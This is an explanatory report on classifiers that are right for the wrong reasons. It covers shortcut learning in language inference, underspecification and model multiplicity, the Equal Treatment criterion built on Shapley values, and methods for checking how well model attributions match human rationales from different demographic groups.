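# Models right for the wrong reasons: fairness failures that appear in explanations but not in task accuracy

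## What does it mean for a model to be right for the wrong reasons?

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels texts as positive or negative. *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a film review as positive because it contains the word "Shrek". The word is the name of a film and expresses no opinion, so a classifier that relies on it will presumably mislabel a negative review of the same film. Researchers call such a model right for the wrong reasons, and a score that only counts correct labels cannot identify it.

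In the fairness version of the problem, a model is equally accurate for several groups of people, so it would pass many fairness checks. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, asked whether such a model might still depend on evidence that some groups would accept as a reason and others would not. In the invented review "This film is sick and the soundtrack is great," a younger reader might point to "sick" as the sign that the review is positive, and an older reader to "great". A classifier that responds only to "great" labels the review correctly, but it uses the older reader's reason and would miss the praise in a review that contains only "sick". How often real models behave like this, and whether it leads to errors, are empirical questions, and the gaps that researchers have measured so far are often small.

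### Where the idea comes from

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons if it has also learned rules that generalise well and fit what experts know about the problem. Its motivating example is a model that other researchers had trained to predict which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had given patients with asthma better care from the start, so the records showed them doing well. A hospital that used this model to prioritise patients would have given lower priority to some of those in most danger.

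Ross and colleagues proposed to fix this during training. A person marks the parts of an input that should not matter, and training then adds a penalty to the usual cost of wrong answers. For each feature x of each example (a pixel, say) the penalty is

λ · (A · ∂S/∂x)²

where A is 1 if the person has marked the feature as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, S is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to the possible classes, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. The derivative measures how much the output would move if the feature changed slightly. So the penalty grows whenever the output is sensitive to something the person has ruled out.

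To test the method, the researchers added a clue to a standard set of handwritten digits. Each training image got a small grey patch in one corner whose shade depended on the digit, while in the test images the shade was random. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary test set scored 99.6% on the altered training images but only 55% on the altered test images, which means it had been relying on the patch. Penalising the network for using the patch fixed the problem. A smaller experiment comes closer to the fairness question. The researchers made tiny coloured images that could be sorted equally well by two unrelated rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time until they penalised it for using the corners, and then it learned the top-row rule. Accuracy alone can't show which rule a network like this has learned.

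Two years later, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reported a naturally occurring case in language. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the test set of MNLI, a large crowdsourced collection of such pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the score rested partly on word overlap. Among MNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the hypothesis follows in 2,158 and does not in only 261.

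They therefore built HANS, a test set in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer half the time. It covers the general overlap rule and two narrower versions, one for unbroken strings of words and one for complete grammatical units. For each of the three, they wrote five sentence templates where the shortcut works and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 pairs from every template, 30,000 in all.

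| Shortcut: assume that a premise implies... | Pair on which it fails | BERT's accuracy where the shortcut works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

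Guessing would give 50% throughout. BERT got every pair wrong when the two sentences only swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

These sentences are somewhat hard for people. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, while linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the correct answer was "follows" (75%) or "does not follow" (77%), which would not happen if they were using the shortcut.

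The retraining result is more telling for fairness. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS, while its score on the ordinary MNLI test went from 84.1% to 84.4%. Some of the gain may come from memorised templates, since BERT still failed completely on certain sentence types when the researchers left those types out of training. Even so, the model's behaviour on thousands of sentences had reversed with almost no change in its benchmark score. A follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019), reports training BERT 100 times on the same examples. The runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but anywhere from 0% to 66.2% on subject-object swaps.

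A model does not necessarily use every shortcut its data offers. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), but this alone doesn't show that a model relies on the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether models use such shortcuts by editing suspicious patterns out of sentences, keeping the meaning relation intact, and measuring how the model's output shifted. It confirmed nine of ten candidate shortcuts for BERT, six for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and none for sentiment models. The "Shrek" review is therefore best taken as an illustration, and is little evidence of how often sentiment classifiers go wrong in this way.

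The problem persists in larger models. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), GPT-4, prompted without worked examples, scored from 54.3% to 100% across the test sets, far above BERT's worst results. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small sample of MNLI. The models got only 39.2% and 45.1% right on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts fail, and a corrective method raised both figures modestly. For models that handle images, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 misleading patterns in questions about pictures and found that even the best of 15 models often relied on them.

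The phrase is also used for a different problem. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies it to the reasoning steps that a language model writes out, and reports that 50–69% of correct answers from three small models came with flawed steps. This finding concerns the quality of the written steps and doesn't show which parts of the input the answers depended on.

### Terms

A model has accuracy parity when it is right equally often for every group on the test data, as when a classifier correctly labels 85% of reviews for younger readers and 85% for older readers. Reliance is how much the model's output depends on a given piece of the input. If deleting "Shrek" changes the label from positive to negative, the classifier relies heavily on that word.

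A rationale is the part of an input that a person or an explanation method marks as the evidence for a decision. For example, one human rationale in Jørgensen and colleagues for the sentence "A warm, funny, engaging film" ranks "funny" first, then "engaging", then "warm". To get a model rationale, researchers use an attribution method, which scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output. LIME, a common one, removes words at random hundreds of times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in output. SHAP averages what each word adds across different combinations of the other words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists further families that use gradients (the derivatives that Ross and colleagues penalised) or a model's internal attention weights. The scores can look odd. For "A deep and meaningful film", Jørgensen and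 colleagues report a higher score for "and" (2.70) than for "meaningful" (1.92), but in the Danish translation the word for "and" scores 0.67 and the word for "meaningful" scores 2.32.

Plausibility is how well a model's rationale matches what people mark as the evidence, so a highlight on "meaningful" is more plausible than one on "and". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines it more loosely as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and Sun treats agreement with human highlights as a proxy for that. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the output. If a classifier responded to "Shrek" but the explanation highlights "funny", the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that this combination may be the worst case.

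*ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets with human rationales, measures agreement with people and faithfulness separately. Agreement is easier to measure because human marks are available for comparison. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and Sun describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. A close match between highlighted words and human marks is evidence about the model only to the extent that the highlights are faithful.

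### Whose reasons, and which group?

Under Ross and colleagues' definition, a model's rules must fit expert knowledge, which assumes that the experts agree. That assumption seems reasonable for handwritten digits and pneumonia, and also for HANS, since grammar determines whether the doctor paid the actor. It is much less clear who the expert is when the task is to judge whether a review is favourable or a comment is insulting, and two people can agree on the answer but point to different words as the reason.

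Reasons can differ between groups, and the literature uses "group" in three senses. For Jakobsen and colleagues, groups are annotators of different ages and ethnicities who mark up the same sentences and whose reasons set the standard. In CivilComments, a set of online comments for training toxicity detectors, the groups are the people a comment is about. Ravuru and Srivastava use its tags for eight demographic identities and report the lowest accuracy among the sixteen combinations of identity and label. For Jørgensen and colleagues, groups are speakers of different languages, and native speakers of English, Danish and Italian marked up the same 250 review sentences in their own language. A single comment can belong to a group in all three senses, such as a Danish comment about Muslims marked up by an elderly white annotator.

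These comparisons hold different things fixed. When annotators differ, the sentence and the model's scores for its words stay the same, so any gap must come from how each group's marks relate to those scores. When the people in the text differ, the texts usually differ too, and some may be harder to classify. A comparison between languages changes both the words the model receives and the people who mark them. A result about one kind of group therefore doesn't establish the same result for another. For example, a toxicity detector could treat comments about every religion alike and still give high scores to the words that only some readers find insulting.

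### Three kinds of failure

A claim that a model's reasons are unequal can also refer to several kinds of failure. The most familiar is that the model uses a group marker, such as a name or an identity word, or a stand-in for one, such as a postcode that tracks ethnicity. A toxicity detector does this if it rates a comment as more toxic for containing the word "Muslim". Researchers can check for this with a counterfactual swap, changing only the marker to see whether the output changes.

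A model can ignore all markers of identity, such as names, and still rely on reasons that match some people's better than others'. The classifier that responds to "great" and ignores "sick" does this. Swapping names or identity words would not reveal the mismatch, because the review doesn't mention anyone's age or ethnicity. Jakobsen and colleagues report a similar pattern in real models, whose rationales tended to align best with those of older and white annotators.

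The explanation tool itself may instead work worse for some groups, so that its highlights are less faithful for their texts. This is a fault in the measurement, whereas using a group marker or matching people's reasons better for some groups than for others is a fault in the model. The measurement fault can still harm people who depend on the explanations.

An audit that compares the words an attribution method highlights with the words people marked can produce a lower overlap score for one group, either because the model's reasons match that group's less well or because the method misidentifies the words the model used. Retraining the model might fix the mismatch but wouldn't fix the method. Jakobsen and colleagues used two attribution methods and cite earlier work finding that the two methods' rationales are frequently uncorrelated.

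## How can accuracy be equal across groups when reliance on evidence is not?

Accuracy parity compares a single number per group. Write f(X) for the model's output on an input X, Y for the correct label and G for the group. A model has accuracy parity between groups A and B when

P(f(X) = Y | G = A) = P(f(X) = Y | G = B)

A group's accuracy is the share of its texts on which the model's output matches the label. If each group has 1,000 texts and accuracy is 90%, the model could be right on any 900 texts in each group. Even a full list of the model's answers doesn't show how the model produced them. For example, two different rules sorted the coloured images equally well.

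### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a sentiment classifier on product reviews from two groups of customers. Group A's reviews are full of words like "great" and "awful", and the model relies on those words. Group B's reviews mostly describe what the product did and rarely use such words, so the model relies on the brand instead. This works because most reviews of one brand are favourable and most reviews of its rival are not. Each cue matches the correct label 90% of the time, so the model is 90% accurate for both groups and an accuracy audit finds no difference between them.

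Then the rival improves its products, and the brand no longer helps predict the label. If favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common, the brand now matches the label 50% of the time. Accuracy for group A stays at 90% because the model wasn't using the brand for that group, but accuracy for group B falls to 50%, no better than random guessing.

Total reliance on one cue is an extreme case. Let r be the share of B's reviews that the model decides by brand, and q the share of reviews on which the brand matches the label. If the model decides the rest by a cue that is still right 90% of the time, then

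accuracy for B = (1 − r) × 0.9 + r × q

Before the change, q is 0.9, so accuracy is 90% whatever r is, and r can't be inferred from the test score. After the change, q is 0.5, and accuracy falls to 70% if the model uses the brand for half of B's reviews, but only to 86% if it uses the brand for a tenth of them. Accuracy for B's customers falls only if the model relies on the brand and the brand becomes less informative.

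### Why training does not rule this out

Training adjusts a model to make few errors on the training data, and developers then test it on held-out examples from the same source. Neither step distinguishes between cues that predict the label equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with similar held-out scores.

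One of their examples is a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the early case counts equally well, and those counts can't be used to distinguish them. Yet about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak in the first case, and under 5% in the second.

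The pneumonia model's mistake differs from underspecification. Asthma did predict lower risk in the hospital records, so a model that ignored it would probably have scored slightly worse, and retraining would tend to reproduce the mistake. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, some model that ignores the bad cue scores just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it. The brand example could be either. If group B's reviews contain another cue that is right 90% of the time, the developers could stop the model from relying on brand without losing accuracy. If brand is the best cue available, they would have to accept lower accuracy or collect better data.

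To see how much reliance on evidence can vary among models with the same score, the researchers trained five copies of BERT from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. This gave 100 models per task that differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Each test sentence mentions an occupation and another person, and contains enough information to identify the right one without knowing anyone's gender. The researchers measured how much a model's probability for the occupation changed between a male and a female pronoun, and then how closely those changes tracked the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. The other task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each occupation, the researchers checked whether a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" scored closer to "a man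 is walking" or to "a woman is walking".

| Task | Ordinary test score, range over 100 models | Correlation with occupational gender statistics, range over the same models | Rank correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution | 96.0–96.5% correct | 0.26–0.51 | 0.08 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.87–0.90 (agreement with human ratings) | 0.3–0.7 | 0.21 |

Earlier work on pronouns found correlations between 0.31 and 0.55 across quite different types of model, so changing only the seed produced about as much variation as changing the type. The low figures in the last column mean that picking the most accurate model would do little to select for or against reliance on gender, and that high accuracy didn't require strong reliance on it.

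This experiment provides limited evidence about groups. The correlation measures how consistently a model follows the occupational statistics, so small but regular preferences could produce a high value. The researchers also didn't report accuracy separately for sentences about men and women. A smaller test in the same paper measured accuracy by group, using ten classifiers of skin conditions that differed only in the starting weights of their fine-tuned layers. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. The variation looked larger than sampling noise would explain for only one skin type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03), and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. If the effect is real, even accuracy parity depends partly on the random seed that sets those starting weights.

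Newer language models show a similar pattern. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten versions of the 410-million-parameter language model Pythia that differed only in their random seed. The bias score was the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model favoured the stereotyped version over its opposite. Overall scores on one benchmark spanned only 3.94 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19.44. Some categories contain fewer than 100 pairs, so part of that spread may be noise. Sentence preferences are also only indirect evidence of what a model would rely on in a task.

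### Model multiplicity

Closely related research studies model multiplicity, also known as the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set for a task contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a general definition in which two models exhibit multiplicity if they differ by no more than a set tolerance on every chosen measure of performance, but by more than a set threshold on some further measure. This definition covers the problem in this report's title when the performance measures are accuracy for group A and accuracy for group B, and the further measure is reliance on the brand.

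Models in a Rashomon set may give different answers to the same input (predictive multiplicity) or reach their equal performance by different internal routes (procedural multiplicity). In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured both in pools of 100 networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy within a pool typically varied by less than half a percentage point around 86%, yet for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best networks disagreed about the label. When pairs of networks agreed on an input, the features with the highest attribution scores overlapped only partly. On tabular data, this overlap was generally lowest when the networks had started from different weights. Apicella and colleagues warn that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

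The type of model seems to matter as well as the seed. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept only the cases on which all five gave the same answer, and used SHAP to rank the features for each model. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models was below 0.5. For a census dataset on income, the logistic regression's top three features were years of education, sex and age, while those of XGBoost, a tree-based model, were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor who only looked for "sex" near the top would flag the first model and clear the second. Clearing the second might well be a mistake, because the possible values of "relationship" include "husband" and "wife".

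I would not lean heavily on the 35.4%.

The models differed slightly in accuracy, averaging 79.2% for logistic regression and 82.7% for XGBoost. When Thackshanaramana used LIME on five of the datasets, the difference between same-family and cross-family agreement shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Some disagreement also comes from the explanation tool. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by changing either the model's seed or the explainer's. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, but the explainer's randomness caused more on two larger ones.

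### Equal Treatment

Multiplicity research compares models with one another. It shows that training can produce a model that relies on evidence unequally across groups, but not whether a particular model does. To find that out, an auditor has to compare groups within one model. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proposes a criterion called Equal Treatment, which requires the distribution of a model's attributions to be independent of group. The attributions are Shapley values, which SHAP estimates.

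Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. Start with none of the person's features known, so that the expected output is the average. Then reveal the features one at a time and record how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. For feature j out of p features,

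S_j = Σ_T [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

T runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and val(T) is the expected output when only the features in T are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in T come before j.

A model's output for a person equals the average output plus the sum of that person's Shapley values. If the joint distribution of Shapley values is the same in both groups, the distribution of outputs is also the same. Equal Treatment therefore implies demographic parity, which means that predictions have the same distribution in both groups.

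Equal predictions don't imply equal attributions, because different attributions can have the same sum. For example, the model f = x1 + x2 adds a candidate's written exam score, x1, and interview score, x2, both measured from the average. In group A only the exam scores vary, and in group B only the interview scores do. The four kinds of candidate below are equally common. Both features average zero, so in this model each feature's Shapley value equals the feature's value.

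| Group | x1 | x2 | Output | Attribution to x1 | Attribution to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Half of each group gets a total of +1 and half gets −1, so the prediction distributions are identical, but the attributions are completely different. If the candidates with positive totals are the good ones, the model is also 100% accurate for both groups.

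But this model applies one rule to everyone. It adds two scores and has no access to anyone's group. The attributions differ because the candidates' scores differ. Ferrara (2026), one of Mougan's co-authors, argues in the thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that if a classifier can guess people's group from the attributions better than chance, the model is proven to treat the groups differently. The exam example is a counterexample, on the ordinary meaning of "treat". A second model could look up each candidate's group, then count only the exam for A and only the interview for B. The two models would give identical outputs on these candidates and both would fail Equal Treatment, though only the second uses group membership. A counterfactual swap of the group label would distinguish them.

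Equal Treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose 70% of group A's reviews are favourable and 40% of group B's are. A classifier that labels every review correctly has accuracy parity, but its prediction distributions differ between the groups, so it fails Equal Treatment. Passing Equal Treatment doesn't guarantee accuracy parity either, because the criterion doesn't use the correct labels.

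Comparing a model's attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, can reveal group differences that the predictions alone do not show. Mougan and colleagues trained a second classifier, the inspector, to predict a person's group from the attributions. They score the inspector by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Using Californian census data, they trained a model to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. In distinguishing Asian from Black residents, an inspector given only the model's predictions scored 0.502, while one given the attributions scored 0.677. For a model predicting whether people still lived at the same address as a year earlier, the corresponding scores for distinguishing Asian from mixed-race residents were 0.511 and 0.753.

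These results show that models trained on real data can make nearly equal predictions across groups while their attributions clearly differ. The cause could be a questionable use of evidence or, as with the exam, one rule applied to people with different characteristics, and these results can't distinguish the two. The inspector does detect more than a difference between the groups, though. In a simulation where a feature was linked to group but irrelevant to the outcome, an inspector given the raw inputs could identify the groups, while one given the attributions stayed near 0.5.

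One response is to compare only similar people. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a criterion by Wang, Huang and Yao under which matched individuals from different groups should receive similar attributions. Across eight datasets, they found that fairness in outcomes and fairness in this procedural sense varied independently, so a model could have either without the other. The criterion does not flag the exam model, because two candidates with the same scores get the same attributions whatever their group. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) instead keeps the person and the correct label fixed and changes which group's typical profile is the reference point for the attributions. This removes differences between the people compared, but the exam model could still show a disparity, because each attribution in an additive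 model depends on the distance from the reference point.

Matching has the opposite weakness. In the brand example, the classifier may also be following one rule, using sentiment words where there are any and the brand otherwise. A review from group A without sentiment words would then get the same attributions as a similar review from group B, and the model would pass the matched test. Group B would still lose more accuracy if the brand stopped being informative, because far more of its reviews lack sentiment words. To catch this, an auditor needs an independent view of which words are good reasons for calling a review favourable.

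## How does an audit based on human rationales work?

Human rationales can supply that independent view. People from several groups label the same texts and mark the words that support their labels. An attribution method then scores the words in those texts by their importance to the model's prediction, and the auditor checks which group's marks the scores match best. Jakobsen and colleagues designed their audit this way, and it is the main example here.

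### Collecting the human rationales

The auditor starts with texts that the model hasn't seen in training. Jakobsen and colleagues took 480 customer-review sentences from the DynaSent dataset, 263 film-review sentences from SST-2, and 500 multiple-choice common-sense questions from CoS-E. They left out reviews labeled neutral, since it is unclear what would count as evidence for a lack of sentiment.

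The researchers next used the crowdsourcing platform Prolific to recruit equal numbers of people from six groups, one for each combination of two age bands and three ethnicities. They replaced anyone whose answers to a short survey didn't match the profile used for recruitment. Many of the people replaced had registered as Latino or Hispanic but described themselves as white. The researchers point out that this needn't be a mistake, because people often identify with more than one ethnicity. The exclusions presumably left groups that are more clear-cut than the real population.

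Most earlier rationale datasets gave annotators the correct label and asked for evidence supporting it. Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose the label themselves. They reasoned that people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and that an official label might fit some groups' intuitions better than others'.

The wording of the instructions matters too. For reviews, annotators had to mark all the words they thought showed evidence for their label. That wording would be confusing for a question like "Where do you find the most leaves?", which contains no evidence that the answer is "forest". For the common-sense questions, annotators therefore marked each word whose removal would make them less confident in their answer. This second instruction is also closer to what some attribution methods measure, so scores from the two kinds of task aren't strictly comparable.

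### Keeping only the agreed items

Jakobsen and colleagues compared rationales only on items where all six groups had chosen the same label. These were 209 of the 480 customer reviews, 152 of the 263 film reviews and 161 of the 500 questions. They left out the other items because groups that disagree about whether a review is positive or negative will probably mark different words, and an auditor can learn little from this about their reasons for a shared decision.

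The filter also makes the model's accuracy identical for every group. Let y_i be the label that all groups chose for item i. The model's accuracy for group g over the N agreed items is

accuracy_g = (1/N) Σ_i 1[f(x_i) = y_i]

where the bracket counts 1 if the model's label matches and 0 if not. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on g. A remaining gap can't come from the model predicting some groups' labels better, so it must lie in the reasons, or in how the audit measures them.

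This filter removes the harder and more contested items, in this case 58% of the total. Some of them drop out by chance. If each of six people independently picks the usual label 87% of the time, all six agree on it only 43% of the time, even with no differences between groups. Each group that an auditor adds also makes the filter stricter. The remaining texts are likely to contain obvious evidence, such as a single strongly positive word, which people in all groups tend to mark. So the audit may well understate the gap on the full range of texts.

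The model can still mislabel an item whose label the groups agree on. Its attribution scores then explain a label that no group chose, so an auditor checking whether the model is right for the right reasons should report such items separately.

### Scoring the words for the model

The models in these audits are mostly Transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and today's chatbots. A Transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and updates these lists layer by layer. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each list affects the updates to the others. A classifier like BERT then predicts a label from the final list at a special summary position.

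Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace what reaches the summary position. The attention weights of the upper layers are hard to interpret on their own, because by then each position holds a mixture of many words. Rollout first averages each layer's weights over its attention heads (parallel sets of weights), which gives a matrix W. Each layer also adds its input to its output, so rollout gives half the weight to this direct copy:

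A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. It then multiplies these matrices through the layers:

Ã(l) = A(l) × Ã(l − 1)

A word's score is the entry that links it to the summary position in the last layer. Rollout computes this score by summing over all paths from the word to the summary position. Suppose a two-layer model reads the invented review "We were helped by two awesome ladies". If the summary position takes 0.4 of its content in layer 2 from the position of "awesome", and that position took 0.5 of its content in layer 1 from "ladies", this path adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the score of "ladies".

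*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout's scores don't depend on which label the model predicts. This makes rollout awkward to use in an audit. If a review praises the staff and complains about the coffee, rollout may highlight both, while a person who calls the review positive will mark only the praise.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's score for one label and works backwards. Each unit in the network hands the relevance it has received to the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. For a simple layer with inputs x_i, weights w_ij and outputs y_j, the rule is

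R(x_i) = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj ] × R(y_j)

If a unit has relevance 1 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its value, the inputs receive relevance 0.75 and 0.25. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the scores of the words add up to the output. This property is called conservation.

Conservation is harder to achieve in Transformers. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, studied a simple relative of LRP that multiplies each input by its gradient, and showed that attention and layer normalisation (a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer) both break conservation. To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants when computing the explanation. Jakobsen and colleagues used these rules, along with attention rollout. However, the name LRP covers more than one procedure. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based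 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early Transformer versions applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks.

Integrated gradients requires only a model's gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives x no credit, even though x is the only reason the output is 1. The remedy is to pick a neutral baseline x′, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and accumulate the gradients on the way:

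IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is full credit. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. For text, the baseline can replace each word's list of numbers with zeros, and a word's score is the sum of the scores for its numbers. A different baseline would give different scores.

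LIME, which fits a linear model to the effects of removing words at random, doesn't look inside the network at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose the word weights w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) − w · z′)²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, such as "We helped two ladies". The list z′ has a one for each word present in the copy and a zero for each word missing, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the explanation short. If the model consistently gives "positive" a lower probability in copies without "awesome", that word gets a large weight.

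Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME's explanation of one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

### Turning scores into a set of words

People mark some words as their rationale, while attribution methods score every word, so most audits need a rule for deciding which words form the model's rationale. Language models also often split words into pieces that are scored separately, so the auditor has to put the words back together.

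Jakobsen and colleagues kept the k words with the highest scores. They set k to the sentence length times the average share of words that the annotator group marked in that dataset. In the film reviews, this share ranged from 25.1% for young Black annotators to 32.7% for young white annotators. For a 20-word sentence, the same scores would therefore give a rationale of about five words for comparison with young Black annotators and six or seven for comparison with young white annotators.

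Other audits use other rules to select words. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, audited hate-speech classifiers, grouping posts by whom they are about. They kept every word whose score was at or above the median for the post, which means at least half the words. Jørgensen and colleagues used 200 annotated sentences to estimate how likely a word with a given score is to fall inside a human rationale, then kept the words with a probability above 50%. For LIME, first rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each sentence helped. With one of their models, this rescaling raised the share of English words classified correctly from 70.0% to 73.8%, compared with 67.7% for a rule that puts no word in the rationale.

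### Measuring the overlap

Let M be the set of words in the model's rationale and H the set that a person marked. Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model's rationale contains:

P = |M ∩ H| / |M|, R = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Token-F1 combines the two, and the audit averages it over all items:

token-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

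Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either set. In the version that Jakobsen and colleagues used, IOU-F1 is then the share of items on which this ratio reaches 0.5:

IOU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

IOU-F1 = (1/N) Σ_i 1[IOU_i ≥ 0.5]

Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids choosing a set of words for the model. The auditor ranks the words by score and lowers the threshold one word at a time, noting precision P_n and recall R_n after each word:

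AUPRC = Σ_n (R_n − R_{n−1}) × P_n

The result is 1 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

Suppose the model's three highest-scoring words for "We were helped by two awesome ladies" are "awesome", "ladies" and "helped", in that order, and its rationale consists of the top two. Group 1 marks only "awesome", while Group 2 marks "helped" and "awesome".

| Measure | Group 1: {awesome} | Group 2: {helped, awesome} | Gap |
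|---|---|---|---|
| Token-F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| IOU | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| IOU-F1, counting 0.5 or more as a match | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| IOU-F1, counting only more than 0.5 as a match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The groups differ by one word, but the cut-off turns that difference into the largest possible gap. *ERASER*, from which these measures come, counts a match only above 0.5, and under that rule the gap on this sentence disappears. A cut-off can also hide a difference, since a third group that marked exactly "awesome" and "ladies" would have an IOU of 1 but the same IOU-F1 as group 1. Over hundreds of sentences many of these distortions cancel out, but they don't if one group's ratios tend to fall just above the cut-off and another's just below.

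The name IOU-F1 also doesn't always refer to the same calculation. Talukdar and colleagues use the ratio itself, with no cut-off at 0.5. Their median rule would also keep at least four words of this seven-word sentence, so if a person marked only "awesome", the ratio could never exceed 0.25.

Length causes a subtler problem for token-F1. If an attribution method scored words at random, and k was based on the group's own average as in Jakobsen and colleagues' audit, the expected token-F1 would roughly equal the share of words the group marks. In the film reviews, that share is about 0.25 for young Black annotators and 0.33 for young white ones, which creates a gap of 0.08 with no real difference in how well the model's reasons match theirs. AUPRC has much the same problem.

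Jakobsen and colleagues compared older and younger annotators within three ethnicities on two sentiment datasets. In all six comparisons, the models' rationales aligned better with the age group that marked more words. Marking more words may not be the cause, since real attribution scores aren't random and people who mark more words may differ in other ways. An auditor can easily check for this effect by computing the score that random highlights would get for each group.

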